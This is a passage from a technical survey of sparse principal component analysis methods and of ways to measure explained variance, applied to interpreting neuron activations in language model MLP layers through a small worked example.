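2. Hold A fixed and find B. Because the columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors, this splits into d separate regressions. For component j, the program looks for a sparse weighted sum of neurons that predicts the scores Xaⱼ, by minimising ‖Xaⱼ − Xbⱼ‖² + λ₂‖bⱼ‖² + λ₁|bⱼ|₁.
3. Hold B fixed and find A. Compute the singular value decomposition X′XB = UDW′ and set A = UW′.
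4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the matrices stop changing, then scale each column of B to unit length.

The squared penalty matters mostly when there are more variables than observations. Many different weight vectors then predict the scores equally well, and λ₂ determines which one is chosen. An interpretability researcher with tens of thousands of tokens can usually set λ₂ close to zero.

### Penalised rank-one factorisation

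Shen and Huang (2008) worked directly on the activation matrix. They approximated X by zv′, the product of one column of scores and one row of loadings:

minimise ‖X − zv′‖² + γ|v|₁ subject to ‖z‖ = 1

For fixed loadings v, the best scores z are Xv scaled to unit length. For fixed z, the best v comes from soft-thresholding X′z, which moves every entry towards zero by γ/2 and sets to zero any entry that would change sign. The algorithm repeats the two steps until v converges, then scales v to unit length. Each step needs only one multiplication by X or X′, so the program doesn't have to store the covariance matrix.

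Witten, Tibshirani and Hastie (2009) bounded the L1 norm of the loadings instead of fixing the penalty. Their method maximises u′Xv over unit vectors u and v, with |v|₁ ≤ t. For any v, the best u gives u′Xv = ‖Xv‖, which is largest when the variance v′Σv is largest. The first component therefore solves the SCoTLASS problem, and their algorithm for finding it is much simpler than the original one.

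Shen and Huang's factorisation imposes sparsity on v, the coefficients that rebuild the neurons from the score, whereas the regression method imposes it on the weights. For a single component with a limit of k nonzero entries instead of a penalty, both methods reduce to finding the k × k block of Σ with the largest eigenvalue. They can give different answers when there is a penalty, or when there are several components with correlated scores.

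The Python library scikit-learn uses a factorisation of this type with several components at once. Its SparsePCA and DictionaryLearning classes both approximate X by a product UV, where U contains the scores and V the loadings:

| Class | Objective | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| SparsePCA | ½‖X − UV‖² + α\|V\|₁ | each column of U has length at most 1 |
| DictionaryLearning | ½‖X − UV‖² + α\|U\|₁ | each row of V has length at most 1 |

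SparsePCA gives short lists of neurons, while DictionaryLearning gives components that are active on few tokens. Both classes store V as "components_", so they are easy to confuse. The right scale for α depends on the number of tokens, because the squared error is a sum over tokens. With 65,000 tokens, a neuron of variance 1 that follows a component perfectly has an unpenalised entry of about 255 in V, which the default α of 1 would hardly change.

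### Why an L1 penalty distorts the loadings it keeps

Under a cardinality limit, a loading of 0.9 counts the same as one of 0.1. An L1 penalty increases in proportion to a loading's size, so it keeps shrinking the large loadings after it has set the small ones to zero.

If two neurons have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 0.8, their leading eigenvector is (0.87, 0.48), with a variance of 2.44. Adding an L1 penalty, so that we maximise v′Σv − (|v₁| + |v₂|) over unit vectors, changes the solution to (0.94, 0.34) and lowers its variance to 2.39. The squared loadings must sum to one, so they can't both shrink, but making them less equal reduces their sum. The penalty keeps both neurons but makes the second look less important than it is. The regression and factorisation methods do shrink both loadings during fitting, and scaling the vector back to unit length doesn't correct the ratio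 between them.

Refitting repairs this by keeping the neurons with nonzero loadings, discarding the loadings themselves, and computing the leading eigenvector of the block of Σ for those neurons. In the two-neuron case, this restores (0.87, 0.48). Refitting can raise a component's variance but never lower it, and it takes very little computation when k is small. It doesn't correct the choice of neurons, because any neuron that the penalty dropped stays out. Without refitting, some of the lost variance that an analyst attributes to sparsity comes from the penalty's effect on the loadings.

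### The truncated power method

The classical way to find PC1 is the power method. It starts from almost any vector, multiplies it by Σ, scales the result to unit length and repeats. Yuan and Zhang (2011), in *Truncated Power Method for Sparse Eigenvalue Problems*, add one operation:

1. Start from a unit vector v with at most k nonzero entries.
2. Compute Σv.
3. Keep the k entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
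4. Scale the result to unit length, and return to step 2 until v stops changing.

The result always has at most k nonzero loadings, and no penalty distorts them. Once the set of neurons settles, the method keeps multiplying by the same block of Σ, which refits the loadings. The variance never falls from one iteration to the next, because steps 3 and 4 choose the permitted vector w that maximises w′Σv, and for a covariance matrix this guarantees that w′Σw is at least v′Σv.

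A run on the four-neuron example with k = 2 shows both the speed of the method and its main weakness:

| Step | Starting from neuron 1 | Variance | Starting from neuron 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.78, 0.62, 0, 0) | 1.78 | (0, 0, 0.86, 0.51) | 1.53 |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.70, 0, 0) | 1.80 | (0, 0, 0.75, 0.66) | 1.60 |
| Limit | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 1.8 | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) | 1.6 |

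When the method starts from neuron 1, the first Σv is (1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3), so it keeps neurons 1 and 2 and ends at the best component. When it starts from neuron 3, the first Σv is (0.3, 0.3, 1, 0.6), so it keeps neurons 3 and 4. Σv then converges to (0.42, 0.42, 1.13, 1.13), and the legal neurons never rank high enough to enter. This is a local optimum because replacing one number neuron with a legal neuron would lower the variance to 1.3. The method would have to replace both at once to improve.

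Yuan and Zhang suggest starting from the variable with the largest variance, which guarantees at least 1/k of the optimal explained variance. This is less helpful for activations, because all neurons have the same variance on a correlation matrix, and on a covariance matrix the starting point may be a coordinate with massive activations. They also suggest fitting with a larger k first and using the result as the next starting point, which works in the example. With k = 4, the method is the ordinary power method, and from neuron 3 it reaches PC1, (0.54, 0.54, 0.46, 0.46). Reducing k to 2 then keeps the two legal neurons.

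For a layer of moderate size, the analyst can also start from every neuron in turn and keep the best result. With 3,072 neurons and k = 10, one step takes about 30,000 multiplications. Twenty steps from each of the 3,072 starting points take about two billion, which a laptop can do in seconds. Computing Σ from 100,000 tokens takes far more, roughly a trillion multiplications, but the analyst does that only once. Yuan and Zhang's timings also suggest that size is not a problem. On random data with 32,000 variables, their program took between 7 and 25 seconds per component on a desktop computer of the time.

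Yuan and Zhang also compared several methods on 500 simulated datasets, each with 50 observations of 500 variables. Each of the two leading true components involved ten variables. The truncated power method, which had the advantage of being given the correct k, found both components in every dataset, as did a greedy method that adds one variable at a time. A penalised method closely related to Shen and Huang's found both in 99% of datasets, the elastic-net regression in 25% and ordinary PCA in none. Yuan and Zhang suggest that the regression did badly because it starts from ordinary principal components, which are unreliable with so few observations. Activation data usually include many more tokens than neurons, so the regression should have a better starting point there.

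In theory, the truncated power method approximately recovers the true leading component if that component is sparse, the gap between its eigenvalue and the next is large relative to the sampling noise, and the starting vector is close enough to it. The method can succeed where ordinary PCA fails because only the noise in small blocks of Σ matters, rather than the noise in the whole matrix. These conditions are hard to check for activations because nobody knows the true component or whether it is sparse. *Dimension-independent eigenvalue approximation for sparse matrices* (2026) proves convergence for truncated power iteration without assuming that the leading component is sparse, but the result concerns approximating the ordinary leading eigenvector and does not guarantee finding the best component with k loadings.

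### Exact solvers and upper bounds

An exact solver finds a component and proves that no other set of k neurons has a higher variance. The proof needs an upper bound on the variance of sets the solver hasn't tried.

Gershgorin's circle theorem gives a simple upper bound on the variance of any component with k loadings. The theorem implies that no eigenvalue of a covariance matrix exceeds the largest row sum of absolute values. The bound is therefore the highest total, over all neurons, of a neuron's variance plus its k − 1 largest absolute covariances with other neurons. In the four-neuron example with k = 2, the totals are 1.8 for the legal neurons and 1.6 for the number neurons. The legal direction reaches the bound of 1.8, so it is optimal. An analyst who has stopped at 1.6 can tell from the bound that a better component might exist. The bound becomes looser as k grows, because the neurons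 that covary most with a given neuron need not correlate strongly with one another.

Branch-and-bound solvers split the possible sets into those that include a given neuron and those that exclude it, split each group again, and discard any group whose upper bound is below the best variance found so far. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, the first such solver for sparse PCA handled up to 40 variables, and a 2019 version with Gershgorin bounds handled up to 250. Beyond a few hundred variables, the bounds ruled out too few sets.

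Bertsimas and colleagues use a cutting-plane method instead. It represents each set of neurons as a list of zeros and ones, starts with one set, and computes the largest eigenvalue of that set's block of the covariance matrix. From that calculation it derives a linear inequality that limits the variance of every set. It then tries the set with the highest variance allowed by all the inequalities so far, and repeats these steps until the highest variance found equals the highest allowed. The method solved problems with k = 5 and 300 variables exactly.

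For larger problems, Bertsimas and colleagues solve a relaxation, an easier problem whose optimum can't be lower than the true one. The usual relaxation replaces v with the matrix V = vv′, which makes the variance linear in V, and then drops the requirement that V come from a single vector. Standard solvers for this need memory proportional to p⁶ and fail at around 300 variables. Bertsimas and colleagues found a relaxation that needs less computation and rounded its solution to a sparse vector. The variance this vector explained was typically 1–2% below the upper bound, after minutes for hundreds of variables and hours for thousands. That is slow for exploring many layers, but an analyst could use it to check a few important components.

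### Splitting the neurons into blocks

Del Pia, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Efficient Sparse PCA via Block-Diagonalization*, speed up exact solvers by splitting the neurons into blocks. Their method ignores every covariance whose absolute value is at most a threshold ε, then puts two neurons in the same block if a chain of the remaining covariances connects them. It solves sparse PCA separately in each block and keeps the best component.

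This is possible because, once the covariances between blocks are zero, some optimal component lies entirely within one block. The variance of any vector is then an average of the variances of its parts, each scaled to unit length, weighted by the parts' squared lengths before scaling. An average can't exceed its largest member, so the scaled part with the highest variance does at least as well as the whole vector. The method loses at most kε of variance by ignoring covariances.

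With ε = 0.3, the four-neuron example separates into its legal and number pairs. On average across eight real datasets with k between 2 and 15, the method was 100 times faster than branch and bound alone and lost 0.61% of the variance, although the average loss on one dataset was 4.8%. Del Pia and colleagues also applied it to datasets with up to 100,000 variables, but there they used a fast approximate algorithm inside the blocks.

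The tests used data such as gene expression and online posts, not activations. MLP neurons may separate into blocks less well, because a single neuron with moderate covariances to two groups is enough to merge them, and polysemantic neurons are likely to have such covariances. If most of a layer ends up in one block, the method saves little time. The analyst can check this quickly by counting the neurons in the largest block at several thresholds.

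### Finding later components by deflation

Most of these methods find one component at a time. To find the next, the analyst removes the first component v from the covariance matrix and fits again. This is deflation, and Yuan and Zhang use the version

Σ′ = (I − vv′)Σ(I − vv′)

where Σ′ is the new covariance matrix (the prime here does not mean a transpose). The formula gives the covariance of the activations after subtracting each token's projection onto v. In the four-neuron example, removing the legal direction reduces the variances of neurons 1 and 2 from 1 to 0.1 and their covariances with the number neurons to zero. The number block is unchanged, so the second component with k = 2 is (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71).

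That result is perpendicular to the first component only because the two have no neurons in common. With k = 3, one best first component is (0.65, 0.65, 0.40, 0). After deflation, a best second component is (−0.18, 0, 0.56, 0.81), and its cosine with the first is 0.10. In ordinary PCA, the next component is always perpendicular to the direction removed because it is an eigenvector of the deflated matrix. A sparse component is generally not an eigenvector, so it can point partly along the first one.

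Yuan and Zhang found five components in a collection of 1,000 terms from newsgroup posts but listed the words for only three, because the other two overlapped with them. Overlap makes the later components partly redundant and can make their combined explained variance look higher than it is. Each step also builds on the previous ones, so a poor first component affects all the later ones.

### Fitting several components jointly

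An analyst can require components to be perpendicular. In *A Decomposition Framework for Certifiably Optimal Orthogonal Sparse PCA*, Cheng and Hu (2026) try every set of k neurons for each new component, but consider only loadings perpendicular to all earlier components. This gives the best next component under both conditions. Because it requires an eigenvalue calculation for every set, they combine it with branch and bound and with the division into blocks. If two sets tie for the first component, as in the example with k = 3, the arbitrary choice between them can still change the variances of all later components.

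In *Sparse PCA With Multiple Components*, Cory-Wright and Pauphilet (2022) choose all the components together instead of one after another. They report finding provably near-optimal solutions for problems with hundreds or thousands of variables in minutes or hours.

Fitting several components jointly is harder in theory than fitting one. When the activations lie in a space of fixed low dimension, an algorithm can find a single best component exactly in polynomial time. But Del Pia and Zhou (2026), in *Sparse PCA with Overlapping Supports*, prove that finding two perpendicular components with overlapping neurons is NP-hard even in two dimensions. They also give an algorithm that can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, but the number of subproblems it solves grows roughly as (rd/ε) to the power rd for r dimensions, d components and a relative error of ε. With r = 10, d = 2 and ε = 0.1, that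 is around 10⁴⁶ before constants, so the algorithm is of theoretical interest only. Activations also need far more than ten dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, even 64 components left most of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

The simplest way to get perpendicular components is to allow each neuron in only one of them. This suits a layer whose neurons fall into separate groups, but a polysemantic neuron that belongs in several components can then appear in only one. Components with perpendicular loadings can still have correlated scores, as the legal and number directions show.

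### Rotating first and sparsifying second

All the methods so far look for sparse directions of high variance. Another approach is to find the ordinary principal components first, then look for sparse directions in the space they span. Rotating the components within that space doesn't change how much variance they reproduce together.

The usual rotation is varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958. It maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each component, which favours a few large loadings and many small ones. For perpendicular unit vectors, this is the same as maximising the sum of the fourth powers of all the loadings.

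In the four-neuron example, PC1 is (0.54, 0.54, 0.46, 0.46) and PC2 is (0.46, 0.46, −0.54, −0.54). The fourth powers of these loadings add up to 0.51. Rotating the pair by about 40 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum to 1. The rotated components are exactly the legal and number directions, and together they explain 85% of the variance, the same as PC1 and PC2. The only losses are that the scores are no longer uncorrelated and the first component no longer explains such a large share of the variance.

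Real loadings rarely become exactly zero after a rotation. Chen and Rohe (2021), in *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, therefore add a soft-thresholding step and repeat the whole procedure. They approximate X by ZBY′, where the columns of Z and Y are perpendicular unit vectors and |Y|₁ is at most γ. To fit d components, their algorithm does the following:

1. Set Z and Y to the first d left and right singular vectors of X.
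2. Replace Y with the left singular vectors of X′Z, rotate them by varimax, and soft-threshold the result until |Y|₁ = γ.
3. Replace Z with the matrix of perpendicular unit columns that best fits XY.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles.

Chen and Rohe's factorisation differs from Witten, Tibshirani and Hastie's mainly in the middle matrix, B. Witten, Tibshirani and Hastie use a diagonal matrix, so each column of loadings pairs with one column of Z. Chen and Rohe allow all d × d entries of B to be nonzero, which lets Y rotate freely. Under the same constraints on Z and Y, the best fit with a full B is at least as good as the best fit with a diagonal one.

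Chen and Rohe compared six methods on simulated data with 100 observations, 100 variables and up to 16 components, giving each method's loadings the same L1 norm. Their own method explained the most variance and came closest to ordinary PCA, while the elastic-net regression explained less than half as much as PCA. However, they built the data from sparse loadings and randomly mixed scores, so the principal components were sparse only after rotation, which is what their method assumes. It is an open question whether activations have this structure, though it is plausible that each principal component in a neural network mixes several simpler directions.

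Rotation can only recover directions that lie close to the space of the first d principal components, so it will miss a small group of neurons that contributes little variance. Chen and Rohe's default, γ = √(pd), doesn't give short lists in a large layer. When this limit is binding, the d components together must have at least p nonzero loadings. For 16 components and 3,072 neurons, that averages at least 192 neurons per component. To get lists of ten, an analyst can either use a much smaller γ or truncate each rotated component to its ten largest loadings and refit. Refitting helps in either case because soft-thresholding also shrinks the loadings that remain.

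### Comparing the methods

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Suitability for thousands of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every set | Optimal | One small eigenvalue problem per set | Good at k = 2, impossible at k = 10 |
| SCoTLASS, solved as a penalised factorisation | None in general; can stop at a local optimum | Two multiplications by the activation matrix per pass | Good, with refitting |
| Elastic-net regression | None in general; can stop at a local optimum | One penalised regression per component per pass | Possible but slow |
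| Truncated power method | Never loses variance between steps; recovers a sparse true component under strict conditions | About pk multiplications per step once Σ is available | Very good, with many starting points |
| Cutting planes | Optimal | Solved k = 5 with 300 variables | Poor |
| Relaxation and rounding | Upper bound, typically 1–2% above the solution | Hours for thousands of variables | Useful for checking a few components |
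| Blocks with an exact solver | Loses at most kε of variance | Depends on the largest block | Good only if the neurons separate |
| Chen and Rohe's rotation method | None in general; can stop at a local optimum | A decomposition and a rotation per pass | Good for several components |

The methods differ substantially in speed even on small problems. In Chen and Rohe's test, finding 16 components of 100 variables took 56 seconds with the elastic-net regression, 1.0 second with their own method, and 1.2 seconds with the factorisation of Witten, Tibshirani and Hastie. These times partly reflect the quality of the software, but they make the regression an unattractive first choice for an MLP layer.

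For a single short list of neurons, the truncated power method is the most practical option. The analyst sets k directly and can compare the result with the Gershgorin bound, and the method is fast enough to start from every neuron in turn. For several components, deflation is simple but can return the same neurons repeatedly. Chen and Rohe's method is worth running as well, since it fits the components together and doesn't require each one to have as much variance as possible. If both methods return the same groups of neurons, those groups are less likely to be an artifact of one algorithm.

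## Measuring the explained variance that is lost

In the four-neuron example, with two neurons for legal text and two for numbers, the best component explains 25.0% of the variance with one nonzero loading, 45.0% with two, 49.6% with three and 57.7% with all four (PC1). The third neuron adds only 4.6 points because it is one number neuron without the other. Including the other then adds 8.1 points.

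Analysts usually want several components, but the variances of sparse components can't simply be added to get the total explained variance. Statisticians have proposed several other measures, and on some data the choice of measure affects the result as much as the sparsity does.

### Why the variances do not add up

The variances of ordinary principal components can be added to get the total variance they explain, because their loadings are perpendicular and their scores are uncorrelated. Sparse components usually lack at least one of these properties, so adding their variances can count the same variance twice.

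*From explained variance of correlated components to PCA without orthogonality constraints* (Chavent and Chavent, 2024) gives an extreme case. Suppose the principal components of a dataset have variances of 9, 4 and 1, for a total of 14. Two different directions close to PC1 each have a variance of about 9, so their variances add up to about 18, which is more than the dataset's total.

The four-neuron example has the same problem at k = 3. The best component combines the legal neurons with either one of the number neurons, so the directions (0.65, 0.65, 0.40, 0) and (0.65, 0.65, 0, 0.40) each explain 49.6% of the variance. Adding these gives 99.2%, but no two directions can together explain more than 85%, the combined share of PC1 and PC2.

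### Adjusted variance

Zou and colleagues proposed counting only the new variance each component adds. The first component's variance counts in full. For each later component, the analyst regresses its scores on the scores of all earlier components and counts the variance of the residuals.

A QR decomposition does this in one step. It factors the matrix of scores as XZ = QR, where the columns of Z are the components, the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, and R has zeros below its diagonal. The adjusted variances are the squared diagonal entries of R divided by the number of tokens.

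In the example, the legal direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) has a variance of 1.8, the number direction (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) has a variance of 1.6, and their scores have a covariance of 0.6. The legal scores account for 0.6²/1.8 = 0.2 of the number scores' 1.6, which leaves 1.4. The adjusted total is 1.8 + 1.4 = 3.2, or 80% of the total variance of 4.

The result depends on the order of the components. If the number direction comes first, the total is 1.6 + 1.575 = 3.175, or 79.4%. Zou and colleagues don't consider this a problem because PCA has a natural order, but methods that fit all components together may not have one. Chavent and Chavent therefore propose a version that doesn't depend on order. It measures each component's scores along its own axis, using the set of perpendicular axes that makes the total largest. In the example, this gives 82.3%.

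### Variance explained by projection

Shen and Huang, in *Sparse principal component analysis via regularized low rank matrix approximation*, took a different approach, which starts from the activations instead of the scores. Replace each activation with the nearest point in the space that the components span:

X̂ = XZ(Z′Z)⁻¹Z′

The middle factor in the formula for the reconstruction X̂, (Z′Z)⁻¹, corrects for components that are not perpendicular. The explained variance is the total variance of X̂ divided by that of X. The squared error of the reconstruction makes up the rest of the variance, so the explained variance equals one minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

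The legal and number directions are perpendicular, so the correction changes nothing. Together they explain (1.8 + 1.6)/4 = 85% of the variance, the same as PC1 and PC2, which span the same plane. The legal direction alone explains only 78% as much variance as PC1, but the two directions together lose nothing. Adding up the losses of individual components would therefore overstate the variance lost to sparsity here.

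Chavent and Chavent reject projection as a proper definition. They set three conditions for explained variance:

- For ordinary principal components, it must equal the usual sum.
- For any other components, it must not exceed what the same number of principal components explain.
- It must not exceed the plain sum, and must fall below it whenever the scores correlate.

The plain sum can exceed the variance explained by the same number of principal components, and it doesn't account for correlated scores. The projection measure never exceeds that variance, but it can equal the plain sum even when scores are correlated. For the legal and number directions, for example, both are 85%. Adjusted variance meets all three conditions.

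The correlation counts against projection if the analyst wants separate pieces of information, because the two scores partly repeat each other. But it doesn't make the reconstruction any worse. Rebuilding the activations from the legal and number scores leaves an error of 15%, not 20%.

### Rebuilding the neurons by regression

Projection rebuilds each neuron from the components' loadings. With the legal direction alone, it therefore rebuilds only the legal neurons, even though the scores also partly predict the number neurons. In *SIMPCA*, Merola (2019) defines explained variance as the share of the activations that a regression on the scores reproduces. He criticises most sparse PCA methods for assuming that a component explains exactly its own variance, which is true of principal components but generally not of sparse ones.

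The legal direction explains 50% of the variance when measured by regression, instead of 45%. The difference is much larger for single neurons. Neuron 1 has 25% of the variance, but a regression on it reproduces 45.5%, because it also predicts most of the variance of neuron 2 and a little of the variance of the other two neurons.

The definition of explained variance can also change which neurons are best. With k = 2, the highest regression figure is 52.4%, for a component with loadings of 0.82 on one legal neuron and 0.58 on one number neuron. The second legal neuron would add little because the first already predicts it. Merola considers conventional sparse PCA's tendency to pick highly correlated variables a weakness. For interpretability, it is arguably a strength, because neurons that are active together are easier to name as a group than one neuron from each of two subjects.

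### Comparing the definitions

Adjusted variance never exceeds the variance explained under the projection definition, as Chavent and Chavent prove. Projection never gives more than regression, because the projected activations are one linear function of the scores and regression uses the best one. Regression never gives more than the variance explained by the same number of principal components. The table shows four pairs of components from the example, ending with the pair that deflation gave at k = 3.

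| Pair of components | Plain sum | Adjusted | Projection | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 and PC2 | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Legal and number directions | 85% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| (0.65, 0.65, 0.40, 0) and (0.65, 0.65, 0, 0.40) | 99.2% | 52.7% | 62.9% | 65.3% |
| (0.65, 0.65, 0.40, 0) and (−0.18, 0, 0.56, 0.81) | 84.3% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 84.0% |

Chavent and Chavent also tested whether the choice of definition affects comparisons between methods. They applied three sparse PCA algorithms at 50 sparsity settings to 100 simulated matrices with 20 variables, which gave 15,000 sets of four components. They compared pairs of sets that differed by at least one percentage point under every definition. Adjusted variance and its order-free variant ranked all these pairs identically. Projection gave the same ranking for 89.6% of the pairs. Chavent and Chavent conclude that the choice isn't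 critical for ranking, though reversing about one in ten of these clear differences is enough to change which algorithm ranks first in a close comparison.

For activations, projection is the best main figure to report because it can be compared directly with the FVU of a sparse autoencoder. Adjusted variance is a useful second figure because a large gap between the two means that the components' scores overlap, as in the third row of the table.

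Reports also differ in what they divide the explained variance by. *Orthogonal Sparse PCA and Covariance Estimation via Procrustes Reformulation* (2016) gives both formulas, adopts projection, and divides the result by the variance that the same number of principal components explain. On that scale, the legal and number pair scores 100% by projection and 94% by adjusted variance. Dividing this way isolates the variance lost to sparsity but doesn't show how much the principal components themselves leave unexplained. Dividing by the total variance can give a figure close to 100% when PC1 is dominant, whatever the other components do.

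### A guaranteed minimum

PC1's loadings set a lower limit on how much variance the best sparse component can explain. If s is the sum of PC1's squared loadings on a set of neurons, the best component that uses only those neurons explains at least s times as much variance as PC1.

To prove this, call PC1 v and its variance λ. The covariance matrix Σ equals λvv′ plus a similar term for every other principal component, and none of those terms can make a variance negative. Any unit vector w therefore satisfies

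w′Σw ≥ λ(v′w)²

We construct w by keeping v's loadings on S, setting the others to zero, and dividing by √s to restore unit length. Then v′w = s/√s = √s, so w has a variance of at least λs. The best component on S has at least as much variance as w.

If the analyst can choose S freely, the k neurons with the largest squared loadings are the obvious choice. All p squared loadings sum to one, so they average 1/p, and the k largest average at least that much. Their sum is then at least k/p, and the best component with k loadings keeps at least k/p of PC1's variance. In the four-neuron example, the limits and the actual results are:

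| k | k/p | Sum of the k largest squared loadings | Actual share of PC1's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% | 43% |
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 78% |
| 3 | 75% | 79% | 86% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a real layer, the bound k/p is too low to be useful. With 40 nonzero loadings among 4,096 neurons, it guarantees only 0.98% of PC1's variance, or 0.05% of the total variance if PC1 explains 5% of it. The sum of PC1's 40 largest squared loadings is a more informative bound and takes almost no extra work to compute. If PC1's loadings looked like independent draws from a normal distribution, this sum would guarantee about 8% of PC1's variance. The guarantee would be higher if PC1 were concentrated on fewer neurons.

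The k/p limit can't be improved without knowing something about the data. If all 4,096 neurons had the same variance and were perfectly correlated, the best component with 40 loadings would have exactly 40/4,096, or about 0.98%, of PC1's variance. But any single neuron would predict all the others perfectly, so the component would explain 100% of the variance when measured by regression. v′Σv can therefore be very low even when the selected neurons capture the signal, because the signal is spread over many redundant neurons.

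In *Projection sparse principal component analysis*, Merola and Chen (2016) build a guarantee of this kind into the fitting. They regress PC1's scores on a subset of the variables and use the fitted values as the sparse component's scores. The regression's R² is the share of the variance in PC1's scores that it reproduces. As Merola explains, the sparse component keeps at least this share of the variance that PC1 explains. For the two legal neurons, R² is 75%, and the component keeps 87% by the regression definition. An analyst can add neurons until R² reaches a chosen level.

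### Losses on real data

The standard test for sparse PCA is a dataset of 13 measurements on 180 pitprops, the timbers that support the roofs of mines. Zou and colleagues used it to compare six ordinary components with six sparse ones from each of several methods. The plain sums below are totals of the individual variances they list.

| Method | Nonzero loadings | Plain sum | Adjusted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
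| Ordinary PCA | 78 | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| SCoTLASS | 47 | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| PCA with small loadings set to zero | 47 | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Elastic-net regression | 18 | 80.5% | 75.8% |
| PCA with small loadings set to zero | 18 | 82.2% | 72.9% |

(Zou and colleagues print 71.9% in the last row, but the adjusted variances that they list for the six components add up to 72.9%.)

The elastic-net regression keeps 87% of PCA's explained variance with 23% of the loadings. Three of its six components are single measurements, each with one thirteenth of the variance because Zou and colleagues worked with correlations. The plain sums are misleading here because they make SCoTLASS look as good as the elastic-net regression. At 18 loadings, they also rank simple thresholding above the elastic-net regression, while the adjusted figures rank thresholding below it.

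The elastic-net components lose even less when explained variance is measured by projection. Their loadings are almost perpendicular, with no cosine between any two above about 0.015, so the projection figure must be close to the plain sum of the components' variances, 80.5%. The same six components therefore lose about 6 percentage points by projection and 11 by the other definition.

Zou and colleagues also fitted one sparse component to a cancer dataset with 16,063 genes and 144 samples. PC1 explained 46% of the variance, and a sparse component with about 400 genes (2.5% of them) explained 40%, far more than the 1.2% that the k/p limit guarantees. Setting PC1's smaller loadings to zero explained slightly more variance with the same number of genes, and the genes selected by the two methods differed by only about 2%.

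A larger comparison shows how the loss of explained variance builds up over many components. Hu and Yang (2026), in *An Interpretable and Stable Framework for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, fitted 15 components to crime statistics with 1,994 observations of 99 variables. Ordinary PCA explains 85% of the variance with all 1,485 loadings. The table shows how many nonzero loadings the elastic-net regression needed to explain smaller percentages of the variance. It also gives the counts for Hu and Yang's own method, which changes the squared penalty so that it no longer shrinks all directions equally.

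| Explained variance | Elastic-net regression | Hu and Yang's method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 14 |
| 20% | 27 | 24 |
| 40% | 123 | 59 |
| 50% | 220 | 104 |
| 60% | 432 | 347 |
| 70% | 666 | 644 |
| 80% | 1,485 | 1,485 |

Hu and Yang's method explains 50% of the variance with 7% of the loadings, about seven per component. Going from 50% to 60% takes more than three times as many loadings. This suggests that short lists of loadings can summarise the main structure of a dataset without coming close to the full explained variance, though an MLP layer may behave differently.

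### Losses on simulated data

Researchers know the true structure of simulated data, so they can tell whether a loss of variance reflects a mistake. Zou and colleagues built ten variables from three hidden factors, with four variables following one factor, four following another, and two following a mixture of both. Two ordinary principal components explain 99.6% of the variance. The elastic-net regression, given the correct number of nonzero loadings, found the two groups of four exactly but explained only 80.4%.

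The two sparse components are correct despite that loss. They leave out the last two variables, which contain about 19% of the variance, but their scores determine those variables almost completely. Regressing all ten variables on the two scores would reproduce about 99.6% of the variance, the same as PCA. Simple thresholding chose the two mixed variables for its first component instead of two that belonged there, yet it explained 77.4% of the variance, only three percentage points less than the correct answer. A method can therefore choose the wrong variables and still explain nearly as much variance as the correct answer.

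Hu and Yang simulated a harder case 50 times, with 100 observations of 300 variables. Five hidden factors each controlled 50 variables, and the other 50 variables mixed two or three factors. They allowed each component 50 nonzero loadings. They report in the text that their method explained 68.7% of the variance and the elastic-net regression 56.5%, but their tables give 65.7% for their method in the same setting. With 900 variables, their method explained only 54.6% and the elastic-net regression 14.4%.

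These results compare two sparse methods but don't show how much explained variance is lost to sparsity, because Hu and Yang give no figure for ordinary PCA on the same data. In a smaller test, they report that PC1 explains 97.6% of the variance of ten variables, but the factors they describe imply about 89%, which raises doubts about their figures. The large drop at 900 variables is also less relevant to activations, where observations are rarely scarce.

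Bauer (2025), in *Beyond Regularization*, avoids the problem of adding up variances by changing the components. The method looks for blocks of variables that don't correlate with variables in other blocks. It then runs ordinary PCA inside each block and sets the loadings on all other variables to zero. The loadings are perpendicular by construction, and if the blocks are truly uncorrelated, so are the scores. The plain sum, adjusted variance and projection then give the same explained variance.

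Bauer tested this on simulated data with 100 observations of 10,000 variables in 10 to 50 equal blocks. Using the true blocks gave the most accurate components. Using half as many blocks was still better than using none, but using a penalised sparse PCA method to find the blocks greatly overestimated the components' variances. Bauer explains that such methods pick variables from several blocks to capture as much variance as possible. This is a reason to calculate explained variance on texts not used in the fit, with their covariance matrix in the formulas above.

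In gene data from 34 prostate tumours, Bauer found that a block of 219 of the 12,600 genes had 66.81% of the total variance. This figure is the variance of all 219 genes together, not the variance explained by the two leading components, which use only genes from this block. The fifth component best separated benign from malignant tumours. It used 223 other genes, and its correlation with any ordinary principal component was at most 0.23. An analyst who ranked components by explained variance could easily have overlooked it.

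Neurons are unlikely to form perfectly uncorrelated blocks, so for activations the definitions would still disagree.

### Errors from deflation

Deflation can distort both the components and their variances. Camacho Páez, Smilde and colleagues (2025) summarise their earlier work in *All sparse PCA models are wrong, but some are useful. Part III*. They had found that, even on simple data without noise, sparse PCA could fail to recover the true structure when components shared variables, and algorithms based on deflation could create artefacts in the later components. Requiring uncorrelated scores or perpendicular loadings prevented large artefacts, but they say it is poorly understood how these requirements restrict the solutions. They judged elastic-net regression the best of the algorithms they considered.

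The last pair in the comparison table shows how such errors can arise. Its two components have six nonzero loadings in total and explain 81.6% of the variance by projection, while the legal and number directions explain 85% with only four. The pair does worse because its first component was chosen as the best single component at k = 3.

The variance of the second component is also easy to misreport. It is 1.27 on the deflated covariance matrix but 1.39 on the original one. Adding 1.27 to the first component's 1.98 gives 81.3% of the total, which matches none of the definitions. The analyst should therefore keep only the loadings from deflation and calculate the explained variance of all the components together from the original activations.

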